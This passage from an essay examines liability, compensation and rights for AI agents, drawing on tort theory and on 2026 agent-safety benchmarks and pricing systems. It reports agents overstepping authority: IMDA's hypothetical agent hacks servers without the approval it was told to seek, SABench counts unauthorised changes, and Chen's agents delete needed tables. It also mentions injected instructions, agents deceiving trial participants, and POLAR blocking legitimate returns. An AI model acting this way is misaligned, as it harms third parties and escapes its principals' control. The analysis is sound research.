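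Coleman and Kraus (1986), in *Rethinking the Theory of Legal Rights*, report that Feinberg and Thomson both think the hiker owes the owner compensation. This doesn't support the compensability test, because the danger is what justifies the entry, and the payment only determines who bears the cost. A hiker who breaks in on a sunny afternoon to look around still acts wrongly, even after leaving $80 for the window. A hiker caught in the blizzard without money is still justified in breaking in, and leaves with a debt to the owner.

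With a budget of $100, the compensability test gets both cases wrong. It permits the $80 visit on a sunny afternoon. If the food and furniture are worth $3,000, it forbids taking shelter, so the hiker's robot guide would leave its owner in the snow. A designer could raise the budget for emergencies, but the robot's decision would then depend on the danger, which the test does not measure.

### A fee or redress for a wrong

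Coleman and Kraus use the cabin example to examine whether a liability rule, which lets others take something at a price set by a court, protects a right at all. On what they call the classical liberal view, a right gives its holder control. If a company may cross a farmer's field whenever it pays for the damage, the rule protects the farmer's wealth but not the right, because the farmer no longer decides who enters the field.

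Coleman and Kraus do not accept this view as it stands. They argue that a right to a field does not settle what others may do there until a further rule gives the right its content. Under one such rule, either agreement beforehand or payment afterwards makes a taking legitimate, and an owner who is paid in full has no further complaint. Under another, only agreement makes a taking legitimate. Someone who takes without agreement still has to pay, and the payment makes up for some of the effects, but the taking is still a wrong.

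The same $40 can therefore be a fee or redress. Coleman and Kraus give the example of a company that blasts rock with proper care, damages a nearby garage and has to pay. The payment can plausibly be seen as a condition of being allowed to blast, and they read the shipowner's payment in *Vincent v. Lake Erie* the same way. A drunk driver who hits someone also has to pay, but nobody thinks the payment buys permission to drive drunk. An agent that only checks whether a payment fits its budget would treat the blasting and the drunk driving alike.

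Coleman and Kraus think the choice between these rules depends on what rights are for. If rights exist to make people better off, there is a strong argument for payment in Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's *Property Rules Versus Liability Rules* (1996). A court may know roughly how much harm a factory's smoke does, but not what it would cost the factory to prevent it. If the factory has to pay for the harm, it can use its own knowledge of that cost to decide whether to prevent it. Suppose the harm is $100. A factory that can fit a filter for $60 will do so, and one that would have to spend $150 will pay the $100 instead. A court order to stop the smoke would make the second factory spend $150 to prevent $100 of harm, unless it could reach a deal with its neighbours.

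This argument is about smoke and similar harms. Kaplow and Shavell favour property rules for physical possessions because they worry about endless takers, and that worry would presumably apply to the garden too. If any robot could cross it for the assessed damage of $0, the neighbour's only defence would be to build a fence. So a person who cares only about welfare can still want the robot to ask permission. Coleman and Kraus point out more generally that giving people control is sometimes the best way to promote their welfare.

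### Rights that have no price

The factory example depends on the figure of $100. Philosophers call two values incommensurable if no common scale can measure both, and many people think this is true of money and freedom of worship, for example. The legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin argued in *Compensation and Commensurability* (1993) that compensation can make sense even then. On a "commodified" view, a harm is worth a certain sum and payment makes up for it. On a noncommodified view, payment makes the wrongdoer recognise the wrong and shows victims that others take their rights seriously, without implying that the money equals what they lost.

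The $100,000 awarded to the Jacques is easier to understand on the second view, since nobody could have reached that figure by valuing a path through the snow. But Radin's account is less helpful to a designer who wants an agent to pay automatically. If the robot transfers $50 to the neighbour after each crossing and its owner never hears about it, nobody has recognised that a wrong was done.

People can still choose between incommensurable values. A town can buy an ambulance instead of repairing its library without measuring both in the same unit. But incommensurability does mean that the $5,000 a designer enters in a robot's budget for an unlawful search is a number the designer chose, not a measure of what the right is worth.

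American courts face a version of this problem when someone asks for a preliminary injunction against a government that may be violating the Constitution. Most federal appeals courts presume irreparable injury in such cases, so the plaintiff does not have to prove it. In DiSarro's survey of these courts, some presumed it only for certain rights, such as free speech, and the First Circuit declined to presume it at all. The presumption matters because more than 95% of these cases end before trial, and a preliminary ruling often determines how they settle.

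DiSarro argues that courts should drop the presumption. The Supreme Court has rejected it for claims under federal statutes and has never approved it for constitutional ones. If the harm is serious and obvious, the plaintiff can easily prove it, so the presumption matters mainly when the harm is slight. DiSarro suspects that judges rely on it to avoid admitting that many violations do no harm, and points to the many civil rights plaintiffs who win only nominal damages. A plaintiff who can't show irreparable injury can still ask for a declaratory judgment, a ruling that the government acted unlawfully, without an order to stop.

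DiSarro takes an award of $1 as a sign that the violation did little or no harm, while Bablitch took it as recognition of a real harm that dollars cannot measure. Each seems right about some rights. If officials stop someone from speaking before an election, money paid afterwards cannot restore the chance to persuade voters. DiSarro accepts that a plaintiff can prove irreparable injury by showing that the government has prevented people from speaking. If officials give late notice of a hearing and then hold it again properly, the violation may have done no lasting damage. But they still would not have permission to send the next notice late, even if they offered to pay $1 each time.

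### Where payment is enough

These authors disagree about what rights are, but their views can be sorted by the kind of crossing:

| Crossing | What makes it acceptable | On whose view |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has refused, and there is another route (the Jacques' field) | Consent | Bablitch; Nozick |
| People would fear it even with full compensation (assault) | Consent | Nozick |
| A life is in danger, and there is no time to ask (the cabin) | The danger, with payment owed afterwards | Feinberg |
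| Nobody can ask the victims beforehand at a reasonable cost, and the benefit is large (smoke from a useful factory) | Payment | Nozick; Kaplow and Shavell |
| The effect is trivial and reaches almost everyone (dust, slight risks) | A large enough benefit, even if some people go uncompensated | Sobel |

A crossing's place in this table does not depend on the size of the loss. The owner of the cabin lost a room full of furniture and the Jacques lost nothing that a jury could price, yet only the Jacques were wronged. A designer who wants an agent to respect rights therefore has to give it information that neither the compensability test nor relative reachability uses, such as whether the owner has refused and whether there is time to ask.

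If the neighbour has told the robot to keep out, it should go around the garden, even if crossing would do the neighbour no harm. If nobody has asked the neighbour for permission and the neighbour is at home, the robot can ask. The hardest case is when the robot cannot reach the neighbour. If only welfare mattered, the robot could cross to save ten seconds, because nobody would lose anything. Nozick would require a larger benefit than that, but he does not say how large.

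## What if the harm is larger than anyone can pay?

Even when money could compensate for a harm, the person who owes it may not have enough. For example, a household robot with a 1 in 100,000 risk of starting a $50 million fire might belong to someone with $1 million. If the fire starts, the neighbours can take everything the owner has and still be $49 million short. Lawyers call such an owner *judgment-proof*, meaning unable to pay the full amount a court would award.

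### Why the shortfall encourages risk

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that the shortfall changes how people behave before any accident. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000, because either would take everything. If *p* is the chance of an accident, *h* the harm and *y* the owner's assets, the expected harm is *ph* but the expected payment is only *p* min(*y*, *h*). For the fire, the expected harm is the $500 worked out earlier, but the expected payment in dollars is only

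$$p\,\min(y,h) = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{100{,}000} = 10.$$

The compensability test counts the risk as $500, so the errand exceeds a budget of $100. But a designer who works for the owner might program the robot to minimize what the owner can expect to pay. That robot would count the risk as $10, a fiftieth of the expected harm, and the errand would pass. Its penalty also stops growing once the harm exceeds the owner's assets, so it would still count the risk as $10 if the fire did $5 billion of damage, a hundred times as much.

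Suppose a longer path avoids the risk and costs $20 in time. Taking it prevents $500 of expected harm but saves the owner only $10, so the robot takes the short path. Shavell points out that limited assets also affect whether people take up a risky activity. An electric utility with $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it can lose only its $100 million.

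The problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Strict liability makes people pay for harm regardless of care, while negligence makes them pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. Suppose a $7 precaution halves the risk of fire, and a court would regard taking it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the precaution cuts the owner's expected payment from $10 to $5, so it isn't worth buying for the owner. Under negligence, it saves the owner the whole $10, because a careful owner owes nothing even if a fire starts, though the neighbours would then get no compensation.

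The owner could insure against the fire but has little reason to. A fair premium for full cover is $500 an errand, and $490 of that would pay for losses that the owner could otherwise leave to the neighbours. In Shavell's model, people who don't mind risk never buy cover if their assets are smaller than the harm, and people who dislike risk buy it only if their assets are above a certain level.

### Other reasons victims go unpaid

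In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish people who cannot pay from people who are not caught, because earlier writers had used one name for both. The effects of the two problems multiply, so if there is a one in five chance that anyone traces the fire to the robot, its owner's expected payment falls from $10 to $2.

Victims who know which agent harmed them may be unable to prove whose fault it was. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a Singapore government agency, describes a hypothetical case. Alice tells her agent to sign her up for a popular class at midnight. The document with her details is offline, so the agent breaks into the cloud provider's servers to get it. This causes an outage and exposes other customers' files, and some of those customers lose money to identity theft. Alice had told the agent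 to ask before doing anything high-impact, but it didn't ask because, according to its written reasoning, she was asleep and the class might fill up.

The fault could lie with the firm that trained the model, the firm that supplied the agent's tools, the firm that built the agent, or Alice. Some lawyers IMDA consulted doubted that anyone could find out what had gone wrong inside such a system. Everyone may also have taken reasonable care, in which case a negligence rule would leave the victims with the loss. The law professor Anat Lior, who is more optimistic, told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances, as when a self-driving car runs a red light.

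Dividing damages among several companies also takes time, because each company's share depends on technical evidence. A family whose home has burned down needs somewhere to live in the meantime, and a defendant may run out of money before the case ends. If the fire killed people, damages could go only to their relatives.

Many copies of one agent can fail together. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, expect many firms to build their agents on a handful of models, so that a fault in one model could affect many applications. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 robots, each with a 1% chance a year of doing $100,000 of damage. Expected claims are $1 million a year. If the robots fail independently, the insurer will face more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500, so $2 million is nearly always enough. If they share a model and all fail together one year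 in 100, expected claims are still $1 million a year, but claims in the year they fail are $100 million, and the insurer's $2 million would cover only 2% of them.

### Damages for a near miss

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil distinguishes "practically compensable" harms, for which victims could sue and collect, from uninsurable risks, where the damages would bankrupt the company responsible and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Damages might be that large if an AI system killed a million people. In a worse disaster the courts might stop functioning, and after human extinction no one would be left to sue.

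The compensability test is about whether money could leave the victim no worse off, while Weil's distinction is about whether the victim could actually collect. A family that would refuse any price for its letters could still sue and receive something, so the loss can fail the test and still be practically compensable. Whether a harm is practically compensable depends on who has to pay as well as on how large it is. The robot's owner could not pay for the $50 million fire, but a big insurer could.

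Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes in which compensation would not be feasible. He therefore wants courts to award damages for the risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system does a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, the court would award compensation for the harm plus punitive damages for the uninsurable risk.

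Weil's example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with a significant risk of extreme side effects. It struggles to recruit people honestly, so it manipulates them into joining, and some of them suffer the side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. Punitive damages would add a sum that reflects what a system willing to deceive people might have done on a larger scale. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* says that developers should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause, and the sum is calculated with that aim.

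In the fire example, suppose the robot scorches a carpet once in 1,000 errands, or 100 times for every fire. The owner's expected payment for fires is $490 too low on each errand. A court could correct this by adding $490,000 to the damages for each scorched carpet, which an owner with $1 million could pay. If there were only 10 scorched carpets for every fire, the court would have to add $4.9 million per carpet, which this owner could not pay.

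If there are *n* near misses for every catastrophe and nobody can pay more than *M*, punitive damages can cover harms up to about *nM*. Weil gives the same limit. With 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can address harms 1,000 times larger than the most anyone could insure, but Weil thinks the damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks if there are only 10.

There may be few warnings of this kind because, as Weil acknowledges, a system that better understood its situation might serve its users faithfully until it had a chance to do something much more ambitious. If such warnings turn out to be rare, Weil would consider requiring a regulator to approve AI systems before release, as with new drugs.

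Developers might also prevent the small harms that warn of a disaster without making the disaster less likely. The robot's owner could replace the carpets with fireproof tiles, and the robot might be just as likely to set the curtains alight and burn down the street. Weil accepts that this is a problem, and proposes allowing punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of further reducing the small harm would also tend to reduce the uninsurable risk. If tiles were the cheapest way to prevent scorch marks, a court would add little in punitive damages for a scorched carpet. The owner would then have no extra reason to lay tiles, but nobody would pay for the risk to the street.

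A court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. If it assumed 1,000 scorched carpets for every fire instead of 100, it would add $49,000 to the award instead of $490,000. Weil wants AI safety researchers to develop better methods for such estimates, and until they do, the awards could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give liability a smaller role, mostly as a "gap-filler" until governments introduce meaningful regulation. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, disagrees, partly because developers know more than regulators about the risks of their own systems. Shavell's analysis suggests that both approaches have weaknesses. A safety rule can restrain poor owners as well as rich ones if they have to comply before operating. But the regulator has to know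 what to require, and an owner who complies pays nothing for the risk that remains.

### Insurance, bonds and funds

Governments could instead make sure the money exists before anything goes wrong, for example by requiring insurance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of a person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of doing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the person pays a premium of $5,000, which is half of the expected harm.

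Whether insurance also makes people more careful depends on what the insurer can observe. If the household robot's insurer can tell which path the robot takes, it can charge $500 for the short path and nothing for the long one, and the robot will take the long path even if that costs $20. If the insurer can't tell, compulsory cover may make things worse. Suppose the long path costs only $8 more. An uninsured owner would choose it to avoid an expected loss of $10, but a fully insured owner whose premium never changes would choose the short one. Insurers may find agents easier to monitor than people, because software can record its own actions, but only if the insurer can trust the record.

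Compulsory insurance can also exclude people who would gain more from an activity than the harm it is likely to do, but who can't afford the premium. Shavell therefore finds that the best requirement may be less than full coverage.

Another way is to make the owner post a bond or put money in escrow, where a third party holds it until the risk has passed. Shavell compares compulsory insurance with a similar rule, which requires people to own a minimum amount before they may take part. Such a rule can work better than insurance when insurers cannot observe how careful the owner is, because the owner's own money is at stake. A deposit has the further advantage that the owner cannot hide or spend it.

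However, a bond large enough to cover the fire would tie up $50 million against an expected loss of $500, and the owner has only $1 million. Shavell describes a similar case, a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of damage but whose expected losses are about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude firms that would gladly have paid the $100,000.

A no-fault fund pays victims without making them prove that anyone was careless. Shavell mentions more limited funds in New Jersey and New York, which paid people injured in car accidents who could not collect the damages a court had awarded. A fund for AI agents could pay Alice's fellow customers before anyone worked out which company was to blame. But if every owner contributes the same amount, taking the longer path saves nobody any money. The fund could sue careless owners afterwards. Carelessness would again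 be difficult to prove, but victims would not have to wait for their money. IMDA's group discussed a related idea, in which one company with enough money would compensate the victims and then recover contributions from the others.

| | Owner cannot pay | Nobody can prove fault | Owner takes too little care | Many agents fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Cured up to the insured amount | Remains | Cured only if the insurer can observe care | Remains, and may bankrupt the insurer |
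| Bond or escrow | Cured up to the amount deposited | Remains | Reduced, depending on the size of the deposit | Cured only if each agent has its own full bond |
| No-fault fund | Cured up to the size of the fund | Cured | Remains, unless careful owners contribute less | Remains if losses exceed the fund |

None of these arrangements can restore victims who have died, and none would survive a catastrophe that brought down the courts and the banks.

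### Who would have to pay in late 2026

In the United States, the Trump administration would rather rely on existing liability law than write new AI safety rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that there are few precedents on whether the developer of a rogue agent or the business using it has to pay. Which of them is liable could decide whether victims collect anything, since a large developer may have billions of dollars and a user very little. Weil and colleagues give the extreme example of terrorists who misuse AI and are unlikely to have much money that a court can reach. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that, under current law, courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable if the courts see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to prove negligence.

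Two proposals in Congress would make it easier to hold defendants with money liable. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The Senate bill also includes criminal liability, and the threat of prison may deter someone who has no assets to lose. Shavell adds that such penalties are costly for society to impose.

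Most of the group that Singapore's IMDA convened thought existing common law could deal with many cases involving agents. The group also discussed holding some companies strictly liable up to a fixed cap, which would make the risk easier to insure but leave victims to bear any loss above the cap. The United States has capped the liability of nuclear plants since 1957, and Weil objects that such a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims, not to prevent catastrophes. IMDA left insurance for future work, but Weil's proposals, as Harvard College (2026) summarised them for a talk in February, include insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities.

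The European Union has gone furthest. Its new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, including AI and other software, regardless of fault (Inside Privacy, 2026). Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after December 8 and includes presumptions that make a claim easier to prove (Reed Smith, *EU Product Liability Directive*). If a defect in a new household robot burned down a street, the neighbours could claim against its manufacturer without showing that anyone had been careless. But if the manufacturer was a small company with $1 million and no insurance, the neighbours would still be $49 million short.

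## How do existing agent systems use prices, undo and compensation?

Several software systems published in 2026 check each action before an agent takes it, whereas courts and insurers usually deal with damage after it has happened. Some of these systems put a price on the action, and others assess whether the agent could undo it or make up for it afterwards.

### How often agents exceed their instructions

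*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduced SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. It tested 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which is among the strongest available today. Each task lists the changes the user has authorised, and a program flags any other change the agent makes. For example, if a user asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage and the agent also comments on an internal ticket about the same outage, the program flags the comment.

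The agents made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. Among runs that met the user's goal, the share was 12.8%, but this figure partly reflects how the benchmark scores ambiguous requests. If a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email and two emails fit the description, the agent should ask which one. These tasks have no goal to check, so the benchmark counts a guess as both a success and an unauthorised change. On the 156 tasks with clear instructions, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

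The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although both completed most of their tasks. In a smaller test with three models, a policy of asking for confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52–71% but also lowered task completion by 13–17 percentage points.

About half of the runs with unauthorised changes had effects outside the user's organisation, such as a stray email to a customer. SABench measures lack of permission, which was the Jacques' complaint, but not how much harm a change did. A needless comment on a ticket counts the same as a leaked business plan, so we can't tell how many of these changes would pass the compensability test.

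### Charging for risk before the agent acts

Hao-Hsuan Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* sets a price for each action with outside consequences, such as paying an invoice or deleting a database table. A contract first fixes a safe default for every action, a weaker step towards the same end. The default for sending an email is to save a draft, and for paying an invoice it is to prepare the payment for someone's approval. The operator, the business running the agent, can't choose the default after seeing the price. Otherwise it could pick a risky default to make the action look cheap by comparison.

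The system then estimates the losses that might follow from the action and from the default. The price, or toll, is the difference in risk between them:

$$c(a) = \rho(L_a) - \rho(L_{a_0}).$$

Here *L<sub>a</sub>* is the eventual loss if the agent takes action *a*, *L*<sub>*a*₀</sub> is the loss if it takes the default, and ρ is a measure of risk. The calculation resembles an impact penalty with a stepwise baseline, except that the default is "save a draft" rather than "do nothing". A negative toll counts as zero, so an agent can't earn extra budget by reducing risk. If it breaks a $40 vase and then replaces it, it doesn't get back the toll for breaking it.

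The simplest choice for ρ would be the expected loss. Chen mainly uses the *entropic* risk measure, which gives large losses extra weight:

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\gamma L}\big].$$

A higher γ makes the measure more cautious. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of losing $1,000 and its default loses nothing. The expected loss is $10. With γ = 0.01 per dollar, the toll is

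$$100 \times \ln\big(0.99 + 0.01\,e^{10}\big) \approx 540.$$

The toll is therefore $540, or 54 times the expected loss. If the possible loss were only $100, the toll would be about $1.70. Setting γ = 0.001 would reduce the $540 toll to about $17. For the household robot's 1 in 100,000 risk of a $50 million fire, the expected loss is $500, but γ = 0.01 gives a toll only about $1,150 less than the full $50 million. The robot would then need nearly as much budget as if its owner had to post a bond for the whole fire.

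#### Splitting an action into smaller ones

An agent could evade a limit on large actions by taking many small ones. To prevent this, the system keeps a running total *E* of exposure within a boundary set by the contract, such as one company's refunds over a month. It charges each action for the amount by which the action raises a function Φ of that total. The tolls then add up to

$$\Phi(E_{\text{end}}) - \Phi(E_{\text{start}}),$$

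however the agent divides the work. An example comes from a companion paper of experiments by Chen (2026), in *Insuring Every Action*. With Φ(*E*) = 1.5 × max(0, *E* − 50), a $500 refund costs 675. If the agent issues ten $50 coupons instead, the first costs nothing and each of the other nine costs 75, which again comes to 675. The same method would catch a robot that broke one $40 vase per errand, provided that all its errands fell within one boundary.

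#### Irreversible actions

Chen also proves that an irreversible action has a positive price, which the paper calls an "irreversible authority premium", if the action could lead to a larger loss than the default, nothing the agent does later could close the gap, and the risk measure registers the difference. This premium is the toll under the most pessimistic model of the world that the contract allows, not a surcharge on top of the toll.

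Giving an agent another irreversible power doesn't always increase the capital the operator needs to cover the agent's worst action. If the agent is already allowed to wipe a database at a risk of $10,000, letting it also delete a file at a risk of $500 leaves the worst case unchanged.

#### The spending budget

The agent starts with a budget. Since exact tolls take too long to compute, the system uses a cautious upper estimate of each action's toll. If the estimate fits within the remaining budget, the agent acts and the system deducts the estimate. Otherwise the system blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. With a budget of $1,000, an agent could take the $540 action once but not twice, because only $460 would remain.

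A budget alone can let through part of a split action. With a budget of 500, the agent could issue seven of the ten coupons before running out of money, giving away $350. In Chen's experiments, the whole set of coupons is therefore priced before the agent issues any.

Chen proves that, with high probability, the total toll on the actions taken will stay within the starting budget. The proof relies on assumptions, including that the upper estimates are usually high enough, and the paper doesn't test the result on real harm. Chen also doesn't claim that tolls make an agent safer overall, because an agent that doesn't have enough budget left for an action may refuse to work or find a worse alternative.

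### When the agent can afford the damage

In *Insuring Every Action*, Chen recorded 360 sequences of database commands proposed by three AI models, then replayed them under different budgets. With a budget of 5,250, no risky command went through. At 6,250, the average loss was $227 and no agent destroyed a table. At 6,500, slightly more than the price of deleting a table, 53% of the runs included a destructive command and the average loss rose to $947, compared with about $1,075 without any controls.

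A live test gave similar results. Three models had to remove a table that looked unused but other parts of the system needed. With a budget of 500, none of them could delete it. With 6,500, two models deleted it in all five attempts and DeepSeek-V3.1 did so in two of five. The toll worked as a price, like the weight on an impact penalty, and an agent with a large enough budget could pay it.

Setting the budget very low would severely limit what the agent could do. Chen's simulation of customer refunds counts the harm from wrongly refusing customers, because otherwise a system that blocked everything would score best. With a budget of 100, the average loss was $13, but the agent could use only 20% of its powers (weighted by how much authority each action carries). With a budget of 700, it could use 77% and the average loss was $147, compared with $302 without controls.

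Some actions, such as booking a flight or filing a legal document, create obligations to outsiders. Chen writes that reversing such an obligation "cannot be priced at any budget", but the system still assigns these actions a finite toll. In replays of recorded airline conversations, it allowed reservations once the budget reached 750. The compensability test would reject an action under any budget if no payment could make up for its harm, but this system would allow the action under a large enough budget.

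*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) considers operators who try to pay less than they should. Suppose a contract charges 50 cents for each dollar of refunds above $100 and counts each session separately. An operator who spreads $1,000 of refunds evenly over ten sessions pays nothing. Chen proposes combining the refunds from everything the operator controls and charging 50 cents on every dollar, so this operator would pay $500.

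An operator might also name a reliable model in the contract and run a worse one. If that saves $200 and inspections catch it 30% of the time, the penalty has to be at least $667 to remove the gain. Nozick used the same reasoning to show that compensation alone won't deter someone who often escapes detection.

Unreliable software can also be mistaken for safe software. In Chen's tests, about 36% of the commands from Kimi K2.5 were too malformed for the system to read. If the contract treated these as harmless, an operator could lower its tolls by using a model that often fails, so Chen proposes a fee for each failure.

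These rules protect the insurer from the operator but don't establish what a victim has lost. The losses in Chen's experiments come from loss models. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) estimates losses from recorded runs of coding agents. In a review of 300 runs, the reasons for the estimated loss were fully convincing in 54% and partly convincing in the rest. The paper says this review can't replace settling actual claims.

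### Restoring the old state or accepting a substitute

An agent that can put everything back exactly as it was may not need a price at all. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of software agents into five "reversibility classes":

| Class | What recovery would take | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside | Act |
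| R1, restorable | Putting back a saved copy of the earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further step that reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Help from another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing would be enough, as with leaked information | Never act without approval |

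Restoration (R1) requires that someone saved the whole earlier state, that the agent's side can put it back without anyone else's help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Compensation (R2) allows a difference to remain. For example, creating a certain kind of database table and then deleting it leaves behind a small empty table that the database made for its own records, which hardly anyone would mind.

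R2 sounds like the compensability test, particularly because its policy allows a budget, but it requires the remaining difference to be acceptable to the "principal", the party whose authority the agent is using. If your robot breaks your neighbour's vase, R2 depends on whether you would accept the replacement, while the compensability test depends on whether your neighbour would.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for editing files or sending messages. They put 333 in R0, 31 in R1, 18 in R2, 39 in R3 and 115 in R4. Among the 203 tools that change something, R4 is more than six times as common as R2. These counts don't show how often money could make up for the harm, because the classes don't measure severity. R4 includes any message to an outsider. An agent that sends a lunch invitation to the wrong person can't undo it, but the recipient probably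 wouldn't ask for compensation.

The labels are also uncertain. Sufi used suggestions from an AI system to review a sample of 150 tools, and rated 148. Only 75 ratings matched the original label, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 18 R2 tools. Sufi kept five in R2, moved 11 to a higher class and left two unrated. Of the 31 tools labelled R1, Sufi kept one and moved 15 to R2, so much of the disagreement was about whether an action could be undone exactly or only approximately. Sufi is one of the paper's authors, so the review wasn't independent.

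#### When undoing does new damage

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether undoing works. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and a person then changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the person's work. A method that merged the versions removed only the agent's edit. If both had changed the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

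Naiff and Goel warned that reversing old changes carries this danger. A reachability measure based only on the file would count the first method as a perfect recovery, because the file is back in its original state. The person who lost a paragraph might still want compensation.

#### How often the agent has to ask

Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model, to see how often the classes would interrupt an agent. In 1,209 of these runs, nobody attacked the agent. In the others, an attacker had hidden instructions in the material the agent read. Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action in 29 runs.

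| When the system asks for approval | Requests in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions caught, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 |
| Before any action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 |
| According to the reversibility classes, while tracking what the agent has read | 1,904 | 29 |

The classes caught 11 more attacks than the rule of asking before every change, with only nine more requests. But all 11 depended on treating visits to web pages as possible leaks. When Waghmare and Sufi treated those visits as ordinary reading, the classes caught 18 attacks, the same number as the rule.

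Neither rule left the agent with much independence. Under the reversibility classes, only 119 of the 770 ordinary runs that had originally succeeded would have finished without a request. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that constant approval requests can lead to fatigue and superficial consent.

R2 actions also had no budget in the replay, so the system asked about all of them. The part of the scheme most like the compensability test is therefore still untested.

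### Compensating actions borrowed from databases

Programmers used the word "compensation" in this technical sense long before AI agents existed. A database can often cancel a short task as if it had never started, but a long task, such as booking a trip with several companies, can't keep everything on hold until it is finished. In 1987 the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such a task into steps that each take effect immediately, and pairing each step with a *compensating action*. They called the sequence a saga.

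Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, but can't find a rental car. It runs the compensating actions in reverse order, cancelling the hotel and then the flight. The customer may have to pay a $75 cancellation fee. Meanwhile, another traveller may have found the flight full and paid $200 more for a later one. The saga has no step for that traveller, because it is designed to keep the customer's bookings consistent.

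Edward Chang and Longling Geng's SagaLLM (2025) applies this pattern to AI agents. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes SagaLLM as preparing compensating actions while it plans the work and running them in reverse order if something fails.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) applies the same idea to users who change their minds while an agent is working. It classifies actions as idempotent (meaning here that they change nothing outside), reversible, compensable or irreversible. Sending an email is compensable because the agent can send a correction, and so is booking a ticket, which the agent can cancel for a fee. When the user changes the request, the agent goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the change, compensates where it can, and continues from there. In tests with simulated tools, starting again wasted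 14.6 times as many steps as this method and gave results of about the same quality.

Their examples show how far the technical meaning of compensation can be from the economic one. They list a settled financial transaction as irreversible because the agent can't take the money back. For an economist, losing $100 is about the easiest harm to compensate, since another $100 makes up for it. In software, sending a correction counts as compensation, even if it gives nothing to a colleague whose medical history was revealed in the original email.

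#### Scoring the way back

POLAR, the system built by Kang and colleagues, looks for a way to undo an action before allowing it. Someone first writes down, for each tool, which other tool could reverse it or partly make up for it. POLAR then gives each recovery step a score φ between 0 and 1:

- An exact reversal scores *w*, the writer's confidence that it works. If it depends on a condition, such as a deadline, it scores 0 when the condition isn't met.
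- Partial compensation scores *w* × (1 − loss), where the loss reflects a cost such as a cancellation fee.
- An action scores 0 if it is irreversible or has effects outside the system's control.

The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the action if that score is below 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a loss of 0.05 gives 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, so the action passes. A loss of 0.2 gives 0.72, so POLAR blocks it. The writer sets the loss for each type of cost rather than for each case, so a $5 fee and a $500 fee can get the same score.

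Kang and colleagues tried POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. It improved the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. Four of the six models did better on the airline tasks, with gains of 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most shop scores fell, one of them from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges, which customers may legitimately have wanted.

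Even in the airline tests, POLAR may have helped mainly by making the agent do less, rather than by finding ways to reverse its actions. For one model, Kang and colleagues also tested a version that recognised only unconditional exact reversals. The airline tools had none, so this version blocked nearly every change. It improved the score by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests.

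### What the person harmed receives

In the Melbourne gym case, a better booking system might have offered a compensating action, such as adding the stranger who lost a place to the end of the waiting list or to next week's class. The software could then have recorded a successful recovery. Whether the stranger was as well off as before would depend on whether next week suited them, which none of these systems would have checked.

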